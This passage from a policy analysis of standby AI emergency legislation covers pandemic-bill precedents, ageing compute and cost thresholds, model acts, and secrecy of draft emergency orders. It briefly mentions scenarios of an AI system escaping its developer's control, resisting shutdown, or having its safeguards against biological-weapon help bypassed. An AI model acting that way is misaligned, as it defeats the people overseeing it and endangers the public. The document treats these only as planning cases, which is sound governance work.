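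A power that has been in law for years can be as badly suited to an emergency as a draft bill, and relying on the 1984 Act caused its own problems. Hancock told the Inquiry that the Act contained an "error" that confused responsibility for health measures at the border. The UK government is responsible for the border, but health measures there are devolved. He wanted Parliament to change the law, but by the time the Inquiry reported in 2024, it had received no evidence that the problem had been resolved.

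### What the reviews concluded

The government defends the draft most strongly, describing the influenza bill as essential to the Coronavirus Act because departments had already considered the effects of a pandemic and the powers they would need. Hammond agrees, and adds that continuing with the bill and the excess deaths work during the Brexit planning was a good decision. Both had an interest in showing that the preparation had been useful, but the clause headings support their account, and none of the reviewers disputes that the Act developed from the draft.

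MPs were more critical of how the government had handled it. *MPs say parliament was not given enough of a say on Covid* reports that the Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee found the influenza draft had never been published or scrutinised. The committee wanted ministers to prepare new drafts for future emergencies and give them to Parliament in advance. The drafters had most of the 14 surviving subjects on paper by 21 January. If the government had published that text, MPs could have spent two months examining it. Instead, they first saw the bill on a Thursday and passed it the following Monday.

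Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act* quotes the committee's chair, William Wragg, who thought it unsatisfactory that Parliament passed the Act in three sitting days and then could not hold the substantive debates ministers had promised. Parliament had more time for the Coronavirus Bill than it would have for the steel bill in 2025, but the Coronavirus Bill was far longer and covered many unrelated subjects. Few MPs could have become familiar with mental health law, inquests, pensions and investigatory warrants over one weekend.

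Ministers limited the law with a two-year sunset clause, and they could switch many of its powers on, suspend them and revive them as the outbreak changed. But the government's rules did not require a formal impact assessment for temporary emergency legislation, so it did not produce one. Its summary of effects treated the financial costs and benefits as zero in most cases, because ministers would decide later whether to use each power. That was reasonable for powers that might stay unused, but it gave MPs little help in judging the effects of using them.

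Ministers never used some of the Act's powers. In a severe outbreak, the Act would have allowed hospitals in England to detain a mental health patient on the advice of one doctor instead of two. Ministers never brought this change into force in England and ended it in December 2020. They also never activated the volunteers' right to unpaid leave, and ended it in July 2021, before the Act's two years were up. The mental health change came from the influenza draft and the leave was added in 2020, so a clause's age does not explain why ministers left it unused.

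A clause that is never used may still have been worth including. The mental health clause was there in case the number of available doctors collapsed. But it would have removed a safeguard for people who could lose their liberty, and patients' groups had no chance to comment on it while the draft was unpublished. The case for including a clause as a precaution is weaker when the people it affects have not seen it.

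Reviewers have also criticized how governments used the older law. A report on public health powers posted by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) expresses "significant concerns" about whether the 1984 Act and its Scottish equivalent provide for enough parliamentary oversight and protect human rights in an emergency. All four UK governments relied on a procedure that lets urgent regulations take effect before legislators have voted on them. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in a hurry, but MPs at least voted on it before it became law, whereas the regulations that kept most people in England at home took effect without a prior vote.

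The Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, recommended better scrutiny of emergency powers and a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The UK government (2026) responded in March 2026.

### How much time did the draft save?

The case shows that a government can turn a prepared bill into a much larger law within weeks. It doesn't show how much time the draft saved, because nobody tried to write the same law from scratch. The draft also doesn't explain why Parliament acted so quickly. Parliament could have passed a newly written bill in three sitting days if the government had asked, and it passed the steel bill in one day.

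The added clauses are rough evidence of whether officials could have written the bill in time without an existing draft. Drafters produced about 55 clauses between the January draft and the bill's introduction 58 days later. If officials really started on these after 21 January, they could probably have written the original 14 in the same period too, with more staff or longer hours. But some of the additions may have begun as measures that departments had considered and set aside years earlier. The existing draft may also have made the additions possible by freeing lawyers to concentrate on new problems. Lawrence Gostin's team published its model health powers act 19 days after the first anthrax diagnosis, but it was also working from earlier material, so we can't settle the question from that case either.

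The evidence is clearer on how well the draft suited a disease it was not designed for. Fourteen of its 16 working clauses were still useful, and these mostly relaxed existing rules on staffing, paperwork and care. The draft was much less useful for controlling the disease, because ministers had changed their minds about what the government should try to do. Similarly, an AI bill's clauses on appeals or on continuing essential services during a shutdown might work in many kinds of incident, while a power over developers might be little use if the government needed to restrict the people using their models.

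In England, the 1984 Act supplied what the draft lacked. Scotland and Northern Ireland had no equivalent, so the clauses giving their governments the most intrusive powers were among those Parliament had the least time to examine.

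## How can the text be kept current as AI changes?

British officials could leave much of the pandemic bill alone for three years because hospitals and mortuaries worked in 2020 much as they had in 2017. An AI bill would probably need changes sooner, because its technical definitions may stop fitting the systems they were written for, and the laws and agencies it refers to may change. The people who know why the drafters chose a particular wording may also leave, so that nobody can safely alter it.

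The second problem can arise within months. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, July 2024) proposed ways for the US government to detect and respond to AI emergencies. The proposals built partly on the US AI Safety Institute and on the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission. Most of the proposals still make sense, but a bill that used the old names would have needed correcting within a year.

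Careful drafting can keep some of the text from going out of date. British statutes usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", which legally means any of the secretaries of state, so the statutes still work when departments are reorganized. However, this wording doesn't specify which minister should act in an emergency. Definitions of AI are harder to keep current because the technology can change without anyone amending a law.

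### How fast a $100 million threshold ages

Suppose a law covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a dangerous capability costs $300 million to produce today. If the cost of producing that capability falls threefold each year, a developer could produce it for $100 million in 12 months. If the cost falls sixfold, this takes about seven months. The general formula is:

months until the capability reaches the threshold = 12 × log(current cost ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

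The threefold rate is close to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months. Epoch's later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put many tests on a single scale and found faster progress, roughly sixfold a year, which it described as broadly consistent with earlier estimates.

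| Yearly fall in cost | Time for a $300 million capability to reach $100 million | Time for a $1 billion capability to reach $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the 2024 interval) | 22 months | 47 months |
| Threefold | 12 months | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 7 months | 15 months |

These estimates are of computing power, while the threshold is in dollars. Cheaper chips would bring the date forward, as would distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers and avoids much of the original cost.

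Other things could delay it. A chip shortage would raise rental prices, which matters because the AI Kill Switch Act values computing power at current cloud prices. A law that counted failed training runs and the cost of generating training data would also keep more models above the threshold. Smaller developers may not get the full benefit of better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain came from methods that help more as models get larger, and that progress for small models had been much slower.

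The most expensive new models will probably still cost more than $100 million, since developers tend to spend their savings on bigger models. But the law won't cover a developer who can now reproduce last year's capabilities for less than that. This may be tolerable if defenders have used the year to fix the weaknesses those capabilities exploit, though a capability that helps someone make a biological weapon could remain dangerous for much longer. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

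Raising the threshold does not make it last longer for models just above it. If the cost of a capability falls threefold each year, one that costs $3 billion today still takes 12 months to reach a $1 billion threshold, because the time depends only on the ratio of the cost to the threshold.

Changes in chip prices don't affect a limit based on computing operations, but better training methods can still make it outdated. The FRONTIER Act's limit of 10^26 operations counts any later substantial modification as well as the original training, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That stops a developer from staying under the limit by splitting one large training run into two smaller ones, but a developer using a new method that needs a third of the operations could still stay under it.

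### Definitions based on capability

Drafters can define a covered model by what it can do instead of what it cost to train. A statute might cover any model that substantially helps an untrained person make a biological weapon. This definition fits the danger better and doesn't go out of date when training becomes cheaper. But someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies, and the developer may dispute the test. In an emergency, officials could spend the first day arguing about whether the model meets the definition.

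Biden's 2023 order combined the two approaches. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by whether it performed well at tasks that threatened security, or could easily be modified to do so. The model also had to contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so a smaller model with the same dangerous abilities would have fallen outside the definition. The size requirement made the definition easier to apply than a capability test alone, but also more likely to become outdated.

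A definition can also refer to whatever is most advanced at the time. When the administration carried out Trump's June 2026 order, it described the models concerned as general-purpose ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", in wording quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. But "today" could mean the day officials wrote the definition or the day they apply it. If it means the day they wrote it, the definition would cover more and more models, eventually including ordinary ones. If it means the day they apply it, a model would stop being covered as soon as its rivals improved, even if it was as dangerous as before. A statute should give a fixed comparison date or name the capabilities that matter.

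Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A definition based on a company's total AI spending should stay current longer, because that spending is likely to change less abruptly than the cost of producing one capability. This approach suits duties that a company must carry out in advance, such as maintaining shutdown controls, but it works less well for emergency orders, because the dangerous copy of a model may be running at a small company that downloaded or stole it.

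The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* proposes several thresholds, including training compute, and meeting any one of them would bring a system under scrutiny. A model below the compute threshold could still qualify because of its capabilities or number of users, for example. This makes evasion harder, but it also brings in harmless systems, and each extra threshold adds a number or phrase that somebody must keep current.

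An emergency power may not need a size threshold. A licensing law has to let developers know in advance whether they must apply, while an emergency order names its recipient after officials have identified a danger. Drafters could keep a threshold for duties that apply before an emergency and let the order cover any AI system that met a strict test of danger. The order would then not depend on a threshold that goes out of date, but a minister could use it against a university or a two-person company, so the test of danger would have to protect them.

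### Moving thresholds into delegated legislation

The European Union's AI Act lets officials change its computing threshold without passing a new act. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for reasons such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold using other criteria, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

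Article 97 limits this power. The Commission holds it for five years from 1 August 2024, and it renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. Either body can revoke the power. After the Commission adopts a change, the two bodies have three months to reject it, and either can extend that period by another three. A change can take effect sooner if both confirm that they will not object. The procedure is quick enough for an annual adjustment, but the Commission could not rely on it to correct the threshold in the first days of an emergency.

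The United States could not copy this arrangement exactly. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress acting alone could not cancel an executive decision. To block a new threshold, both chambers would normally have to pass a resolution and either get the president's signature or override a veto. An American agency that could change the threshold would therefore face a weaker legislative check than the Commission does.

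In Britain, ministers could change the threshold by regulation if the statute allowed it. But the House of Lords Constitution Committee might object, since the threshold determines which companies the law covers and is therefore more than a detail. As a compromise, Parliament could let ministers adjust it within limits, perhaps requiring a new vote to go below a third of the original figure.

A standby bill that leaves its thresholds to regulations might look current for years while containing no usable thresholds, because no minister can set or update them until the legislature passes the bill. The people maintaining the bill therefore need to draft the first set of regulations along with it and revise both, so that the minister can sign the regulations soon after the bill becomes law.

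New York rewrote its AI safety law before it took effect. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models costing more than $100 million to train or exceeding a certain amount of computing power, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The amendment published by the New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that text with a new article with its own definitions and a section on rulemaking. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

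The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses some of the key definitions in California's law and gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A bill that copied the June 2025 definitions would therefore soon have stopped matching New York's law. The change was mainly meant to match California's law and does not prove that the $100 million figure was out of date.

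### Interchangeable clauses and scheduled review

Drafters can also prepare alternative clauses, as Chatham House recommends for treaties. An AI bill could have a fixed core covering appeals, penalties and expiry, with separate clauses for orders to developers, cloud companies, distributors of model weights and businesses that use a model. Ministers would choose the clauses that suited the incident. If a clause went out of date, lawyers could replace it without rewriting the rest.

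The drawback is that drafters must check how the pieces work together. For example, a clause on cloud companies may depend on a definition that appears only in the developers' clause. Four possible recipients, three triggers and two decision-makers give 24 combinations, even if ministers choose only one of each. It would be safer to prepare and test a few complete versions than to give ministers a long list of options during a crisis.

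Scheduled review is simpler, but its value depends on the interval. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a Senate bill, would have required the Commerce Department at least every two years to recommend that Congress change the bill's definition of covered models. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill as defunct. Two years is too long for a computing threshold, because the cost of a given capability would fall ninefold between reviews at the slower of the two rates used above and 36-fold at the faster. Congress would then still have to act on the recommendation.

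A six-month interval would limit the fall to about 1.7-fold or 2.4-fold. Companies need some stability, so officials need not change the number every time, but they would know how far it had moved.

### Flexible wording and official power

All these remedies leave some decisions to officials, and the more changes a text can survive without amendment, the more freedom officials have in applying it. The first edition of the Center for AI Policy's model act, from 2024, left a great deal to them. It would have given a new agency 12 months from passage to define the most dangerous class of AI systems and 30 months to set rules for deploying them, and required it to update the criteria for permits at least once a year. The drafters did not have to guess what a dangerous model would look like in 2027, but legislators would have had to approve powers without knowing how the agency would use them.

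The emergency clause was just as broad. It would have let the president declare an emergency for up to a year without Congress. Officials could then have suspended permits, seized model weights, limited access to hardware or imposed a general moratorium. They could also have taken any other action consistent with the act that the agency's head thought necessary against an imminent major security risk. That last provision would have covered unforeseen types of incident and allowed responses that had never been debated.

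This account of the provisions comes from *RTFB*, a blog post in which thezvi reads the act in detail. Officials would have considered an applicant's reputation when deciding on a permit. Although thezvi supports much of the act, he feared that officials could use this discretion to keep out newcomers or deny Elon Musk a permit. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, went further and called the proposal an unconstitutional system of prior restraint.

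thezvi's answer is that precise rules have their own cost. A developer determined to avoid the law will look for a design that meets its wording and defeats its purpose, so rules that allow no judgment must be stricter for everyone. On emergency powers, thezvi asks what else a president should do about an imminent threat, and considers it unreasonable to have no power to shut a project down. This is a good argument for having a power, but it doesn't justify every part of the 2024 clause. A president could be able to stop a dangerous model within hours and still need Congress's approval after 30 days instead of a year.

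Drafters can reduce the conflict by defining AI systems broadly, since the technology will change. The statute can still be precise about the required degree of danger, the length of an order and the right of appeal, because these do not depend on how engineers build models. The US administration has done roughly the opposite. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration turned a supposedly voluntary testing arrangement into de facto licensing when it used export controls against Anthropic. The definition of the models concerned is loose, and companies have reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

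### What happened to the Center for AI Policy's model act?

The center had posted the 2024 edition on its website by 11 March 2024 and announced it on 9 April. It released a revised edition on 29 April 2025, just over a year after that announcement.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers or systems it covers | Four tiers of risk, with monthly testing initially required from 10^24 operations and permits for the higher tiers | The largest general-purpose systems; developers spending under $1 billion on training are exempt |
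| Who assesses a system | Panels of three officials, chosen at random, with help from private evaluators | Private auditors, whose findings a federal office reviews |
| Emergency powers | Presidential declaration of up to a year, with broad powers to stop AI activity | Specific procedures for intervention, including compensation for innocent parties |

Both editions include permits, hardware monitoring and changes to civil liability. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), the first edition would have set up a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The second edition renamed it the Frontier AI Administration and would let it require more safeguards before issuing a permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025).

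The main reason for the revision was political. Republicans had won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in November 2024. Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, writes that the new edition was meant to be more "Republican-friendly", with a larger role for private auditors and less bureaucracy. A draft can therefore need rewriting when a different party has to pass it, even if its definitions are still accurate.

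The new $1 billion exemption is much more generous than the old starting point for testing, which thezvi had thought too low. It also brought back the problem of falling costs. Eighteen months after the center published the revised act, a developer could match a capability that had cost $1 billion for about $190 million if costs fell threefold a year, or about $70 million if they fell sixfold. That developer would be exempt unless its total spending was much higher.

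Nobody seems to be maintaining the model act. The center started in June 2023 with four volunteers, and much of that team left soon after the center made its first professional hires. Green-Lowe joined as legislative director and remained responsible for writing and editing the act. He also managed staff and, until October 2024, wrote all the funding applications. The center reached ten employees only in January 2025. A few months later, he warned that it would close within 30 days unless it found more money.

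Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the Center for AI Policy's newsletter, that the center was ceasing operations for lack of funding, although new donations might revive it and some small projects might continue. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* also reported the closure. In the center's last normal week, its staff finished estimating what the act would cost to implement. The newest item in the center's list of model legislation is still dated 30 April 2025.

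The center's website invites congressional offices to contact Green-Lowe for help adapting the act. The text remains useful as a source of clauses, but an office that used it in an emergency would have to check all of it, and might not be able to reach anyone who remembered why a clause was included.

### The gasoline rationing plan

A legal duty to prepare a text does not guarantee that it will be ready. After the oil embargo of 1973–74, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act required the president to prepare a standby plan for rationing gasoline. President Ford signed the act on 22 December 1975. The plan was due within 180 days, by 19 June 1976, and both chambers of Congress had to approve it before it could be put on standby.

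Congress did not receive the plan it eventually voted on until 1 March 1979, more than two and a half years late. By then the Iranian revolution had cut oil supplies. President Carter had to seek approval for a precaution meant to be considered calmly while drivers worried about finding fuel and members of Congress argued over which states and drivers would get less. The Senate approved a revised plan on 9 May. The House rejected it the next day by 246 votes to 159.

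Congress then changed the procedure through the Emergency Energy Conservation Act, which Carter signed on 5 November 1979. A new plan would become available unless Congress passed a resolution against it within 30 days. The president could put it into effect only in a severe shortage, generally one of at least 20 percent. Carter sent Congress a second plan on 12 June 1980, and Congress let it stand. Opponents now had to win a vote to stop a plan, which Congress could previously have defeated by doing nothing. A similar rule would make it easier to update an AI threshold, but it would also let a bad update through if legislators paid no attention.

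Even after Congress approved the plan, the country was not ready to ration gasoline. The plan depended on vehicle registrations, which change daily, and on a system for distributing ration rights to millions of drivers. In September 1981 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, published *The United States Remains Unprepared for Oil Import Disruptions*. The report criticized emergency preparation as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about the rationing plan's upkeep. By then President Reagan had removed oil price controls, and his administration preferred to rely on prices to manage shortages. In 1984 the government destroyed about 4.8 billion ration coupons left from the embargo, and in 2000 Congress repealed the part of the 1975 act that had required the plan.

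The 1975 act gave the job to the president, which in practice left it to whichever officials the president chose. It set a deadline for the first plan but no automatic consequence for missing it. An AI law that required a department to keep a standby bill could do better by also requiring the department to report to a legislative committee each year on the date of the last review and the faults it found.

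### A maintenance routine

A standby bill needs one named official responsible for it. In Britain, this could be a senior official in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs the AI Security Institute. The official should have a named deputy and a lawyer who knows the text. In the United States, a congressional committee could give the job to a staff member and ask CAISI for technical help. An outside group that publishes a model act should name another organization to take over the act if the group's funding ends.

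Wasil and colleagues suggest an AI emergency preparedness office to write response plans, follow AI capabilities and coordinate agencies. Such an office could also maintain the legal text. But it would be drafting powers it might use itself, so an outside lawyer should review each important change.

| When | Work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Compare the definitions and thresholds with current models, training costs and ways of supplying AI | Technical staff at the AI institute |
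| Every year | Check every legal reference, agency name and relevant court decision; revise the draft regulations; hold an exercise | The bill's lawyer and owner |
| Within 30 days of an event on the list below | Review the affected clauses, or all of them if necessary | The owner |
| When the owner or lawyer leaves | Go through the bill clause by clause with the successor | Both people |

The main text should also carry a date after which nobody may introduce it without a new review. Ministers could override this in an emergency, but they would at least know the draft was old. Each clause needs a short note explaining its purpose, the facts it depends on and the alternatives the drafters rejected.

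Some events should force an early review:

- A developer reproduces a capability covered by the bill at a third of the cost assumed in the last review.
- An incident occurs that the bill would not have covered, such as one during a test or on a cloud company's servers.
- The legislature amends a law that the bill relies on, or a court changes its meaning.
- The government renames, merges or closes an agency named in the text.
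- Developers begin supplying powerful models in a way the definitions do not describe.

These events start a review of the text and are separate from the trigger for introducing the bill. Wasil and colleagues recommend "triggers" or "red lines" that would activate an emergency plan, along with flowcharts and contact details for officials, AI companies and computing providers. Their paper is an early proposal and does not set numerical triggers. Contact lists easily go out of date, so someone should call the numbers at every six-month review.

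The same paper calls for regular drills, with officials using the results to revise their plans. Its three main scenarios would test a draft AI bill well. In one, a company loses control of an AI system it is using to automate its research. In another, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and within a few months users find a cheap way around the model's protections against helping with biological weapons.

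For the first scenario, Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government halt development, secure the weights and assemble experts within 48 hours, but they do not identify a legal power for the halt, so a lawyer in an exercise would have to find one. In the other two scenarios, an order to the original developer would not recover the copies, which is why they focus mostly on prevention. A bill that dealt only with developers would fail both tests, and its drafters could either add cloud companies or accept that the bill was not meant for those cases.

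CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held two exercises in 2024. The first, in June, was a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with more than 50 experts from government and industry, and the second followed in September. CISA used both to develop a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information voluntarily. The exercises were useful preparation, but participants did not have to apply a draft statute.

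To test a standby bill, organizers should give its current text and the first facts of an incident to a government lawyer who has never seen the bill. The lawyer drafts the emergency order while engineers from a developer and a cloud company explain whether they could carry it out. Another lawyer then challenges the order on the company's behalf. The organizers record how long the drafting took, what the lawyers had to change, and which facts nobody could supply. The bill's owner has 60 days to correct the text, and then the same team tries the order again.

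The organizers should also vary when in the crisis the exercise starts. If every AI exercise began after a model had escaped, drafters could be unprepared for a warning that arrived a week before the escape. Similarly, Exercise Cygnus was set late in a pandemic, which probably drew attention away from preventing infections.

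## Should the draft be secret?

The people who maintain a standby bill must decide who else may read it. British officials kept their pandemic influenza bill unpublished, and the US government has kept a collection of draft emergency orders secret since the Eisenhower administration of the 1950s. But in 2011 the British government twice published emergency terrorism bills that it hoped never to introduce. There is no public evidence of a secret AI emergency bill, so this section uses these cases as analogies.

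### What would secrecy protect?

The most obvious reason to keep the legal text secret is to prevent evasion. Someone who plans to misuse an AI system could read the bill and rent servers from a kind of company it doesn't cover, and a developer could arrange its business to stay below a revenue threshold. A standby bill may wait for years, which gives evaders much longer to prepare than an ordinary bill does.

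But secrecy can hide a gap in the text only until the emergency. A government can't fairly punish a company for breaking a law it could not read, so the text has to be public by the time the legislature passes it. Until then, secrecy also hides the gap from the engineers and lawyers who might have reported it. And an intruder can benefit from a gap without knowing about it. In the invented incident at the water company, the agents happened to be running on servers that the unpublished draft did not cover.

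The case for secrecy is better for the details of how officials would carry out an order than for the draft itself. An attacker learns little from a clause that lets a minister shut down a model, but could learn a lot from a description of the shutdown controls and the people who operate them. The same is true of an AI system that resists shutdown and can read the internet.

Officials may also fear that publication will cause alarm. Treasury officials had good reason to keep quiet in 2008, because they worried that asking Congress for a bank rescue fund and not getting it might set off a collapse. But publishing an AI shutdown bill doesn't make a model more likely to escape, and members of Congress have already published several. Officials have more reason to worry about revealing when they will use the bill. If word spread that ministers would introduce it that night, an operator could copy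 a dangerous model elsewhere before the order arrived. Ministers could keep that decision quiet for a few hours even if the bill had been public for years.

A third reason for secrecy is that officials write more frankly when they expect nobody outside government to read their work. A lawyer should be able to warn a minister that a power is probably unlawful without seeing the warning in a newspaper. But this is a reason to keep the advice secret, and the government can publish the bill without it.

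Secrecy also has drawbacks. Nobody outside the government can correct a secret draft, and legislators can't object to its powers until ministers want them passed. When the text appears, people may suspect that officials had something to hide. Publishing the draft early gives opponents time to make their case, though only a vote counts as consent.

### Presidential emergency action documents

The American drafts are called presidential emergency action documents. They are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials write in advance so that a president can sign them as soon as an emergency begins. Officials wrote the first ones in case of a nuclear attack. There were 56 in 2017, up from 48 a couple of decades earlier, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University that collects records about them. The government classifies the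 documents as secret and has never released one, and none has leaked.

Older government papers give some idea of what the documents used to contain. Various versions authorized the detention of "dangerous persons", censorship of the news, and searches of people and property under a general warrant. Some suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Nobody outside the executive branch can check whether the current versions do the same.

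Most of what the public knows about recent versions comes from George W. Bush's administration, whose staff began a full review in 2004 and did further reviews in 2006 and 2008. His presidential library gave the Brennan Center more than 500 pages from these reviews and withheld about 6,000. The George W. Bush Library's *Inventory for FOIA Request 2015-0067-F* (2018) lists 52 folders. Most of the material concerns how officials scheduled and tracked the drafting, so readers can see very little of what they wrote.

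Archivists replaced the withheld papers with sheets that list each missing item. One sheet, in the George W. Bush Library's *Draft Presidential Emergency Action Documents* (2022), lists a four-page executive order from August 2005, a two-page summary and seven pages of comments. For most of these items, the library cited both national security and the confidentiality of advice to the president. Officials had filed their comments separately from the order, so a government could release one without the other.

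Another list, the George W. Bush Library's *Binder* (2022), includes a presidential message to Congress with a draft joint resolution. A joint resolution normally becomes law the same way a bill does, so this is in effect a secret standby bill. Its subject is not public. If a president ever sends it, most members of Congress will probably first read it on the day they are asked to pass it.

#### Who reviews them

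Many officials, all in the executive branch, appear to have checked the drafts. The inventory lists folders from the White House Counsel's Office, the Homeland Security Council and the National Security Council's legal adviser. Other folders hold documents for review from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and several rounds of edits. According to a June 2008 memo, the Justice Department was still revising one document because of a recent Supreme Court opinion. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President’s Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) infers that the opinion was *Boumediene v. Bush*, which held that prisoners at Guantanamo Bay could challenge their detention in court, and that the document dealt with suspending habeas corpus.

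If that inference is right, it counts partly in the system's favor, because officials noticed that the law had changed and went back to the text within weeks. The Center for AI Policy's model act has not been maintained as well. But outsiders can't tell whether officials narrowed the power or only found a new justification for it. Officials added eight documents during the review, and the Brennan Center found no sign that they canceled any.

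The records are also relevant to AI. At least one of the documents was meant to carry out Section 706 of the Communications Act, which contains several emergency powers. One, which Charlie Bullock and his colleagues listed by its US Code number, 606(c), covers electronic devices. Another, 606(d), lets a president who has proclaimed a state or threat of war close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication". A National Security Council official noted that the statute was "very broad", and the administration appears to have added three more documents on the subject. The Brennan Center warns that a president might use these documents to shut down much of the internet.

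A draft order that could disconnect a data center may therefore already exist. This is speculative, because the released records stop in 2008 and don't mention AI. Even so, anyone in the White House who wanted to draft an AI emergency order would be wise to ask which orders have already been drafted. A congressional committee writing an AI bill would have no way to find out.

#### What Congress is told

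The Brennan Center found no evidence that the executive branch has ever shared the documents with the relevant committees, and no law requires it to. By contrast, The Fulcrum, an American news site, notes that the government must disclose covert military and intelligence operations to at least the "Gang of Eight", the senior members of both parties in Congress and on its intelligence committees. A draft order does not seem to need more protection from Congress than an operation in progress.

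*What Are PEADs and Why They Aren't Scary*, a post on the Mississippi Law Journal's website, defends the documents as simply good planning. That is a fair point for a nuclear attack, when Congress might be unable to meet and an enemy could use details of how the government meant to keep working. But the need for planning doesn't explain why eight or ten members of Congress with security clearances can't read the plans.

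Secrecy has also made it harder for the government to answer its critics. In 2026 Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, warned that President Trump might use the documents to interfere with that year's midterm elections. The Daily Beast's *Ex-Trump Official Sounds Alarm on ‘Doomsday’ Plan White House Can Exploit* reported that the White House did not respond to questions about the claim. Two former White House officials, Mark Medish and Joel McCleary, described a similar fear in an essay covered by The Nation (2026). None of this shows that Trump planned to interfere. But if the documents don't allow interference, the government can't prove that without releasing them. An AI order taken from a secret file would meet the same suspicion, especially from a company already in dispute with the administration.

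Members of Congress have tried to end at least some of the secrecy. In July 2020 Senators Ed Markey and Michael Bennet introduced the *REIGN Act of 2020*, which would have required disclosure to Congress, and later bills included similar proposals. One of these, the *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025), a House bill, would give the president three days to send any new or revised document to one committee in each chamber, and 15 days after enactment to send the existing ones. Each committee's chair, senior minority member and chosen staff would receive security clearances, but the bill would not require the documents to be published.

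Its definition covers any document or plan that triggers a change in the federal government's operations when the president declares an emergency, so it would probably include a pre-drafted AI order. It might not cover a department's unpublished AI bill, which would not trigger any change by itself. A law meant to cover AI preparation should name standby bills.

### The detention bills that Britain published

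In January 2011 a British government review concluded that the police should be able to hold a terrorism suspect without charge for no more than 14 days, down from 28. Neither police nor prosecutors had asked for more than 14 since 2007, but the review accepted that they might need longer in exceptional circumstances, such as several coordinated attacks. It recommended that the government prepare emergency legislation for that case but not introduce it. On 11 February the government published the Home Office's *Draft Detention of Terrorist Suspects (temporary extension) Bills* (2011), which would temporarily restore the 28-day limit.

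Ministers wanted the longer limit to be hard to get. Under the old system, Parliament had renewed the 28-day limit by order, and a measure meant to be exceptional had become normal. If the government had to pass a new statute each time, it would use the power only when it had a strong case.

A joint committee of MPs and peers examined the drafts. Its chair was Lord Armstrong, a former head of the civil service. Outsiders could take part because the text was public. JUSTICE (2011), a British law reform and human rights organization, gave evidence in person on 29 March and in writing in April.

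The committee reported on 23 June. It agreed that the government needed some way to extend detention in an emergency, but found the bills an "unsatisfactory and unreliable" way to do it, according to UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on pre-charge detention* (2011).

#### Why the committee rejected the method

The committee objected mainly to introducing a bill after the police had made arrests. Suppose the police are holding three people after a bombing and need more than 14 days to search their computers. The home secretary asks Parliament to pass the bill, and MPs ask why the police can't finish in time. An honest answer would describe the evidence against people who may soon face a jury, and could make a fair trial impossible. If the home secretary refused to answer, Parliament would have to vote on the detention power without knowing why the government wanted it.

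Alun Michael, a Labour MP on the committee, told ministers in the Commons that MPs would have no evidence to examine unless they discussed particular cases, but that doing so might prejudice the trials. Armstrong added that some MPs would have constituents among the victims or suspects and would be bound to press for details.

Parliament might also have too little time to pass a bill. In Hansard's *Protection of Freedoms Bill Debate* (2012), Armstrong described a case in which the need for an extension became clear on the tenth day of detention and a weekend followed, leaving two or three working days for legislation. During the summer recess members might be anywhere in the world, and between the dissolution of one Parliament and the opening of the next there would be no Parliament to recall. According to another speech, recorded by Hansard in November 2011, the committee also feared that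 a minister facing these difficulties might prefer to let the limit expire and accept the danger.

The committee suggested letting the home secretary temporarily extend the limit by order. The attorney general would have to agree, someone independent would review the case, and a High Court judge would still decide whether to extend each person's detention. The home secretary would answer to Parliament once there was no longer a risk to a trial. The committee also considered leaving the decision to the director of public prosecutions, the chief prosecutor in England and Wales. It rejected this simpler option because it thought such a serious decision should belong to someone directly accountable to Parliament.

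#### The government's reply

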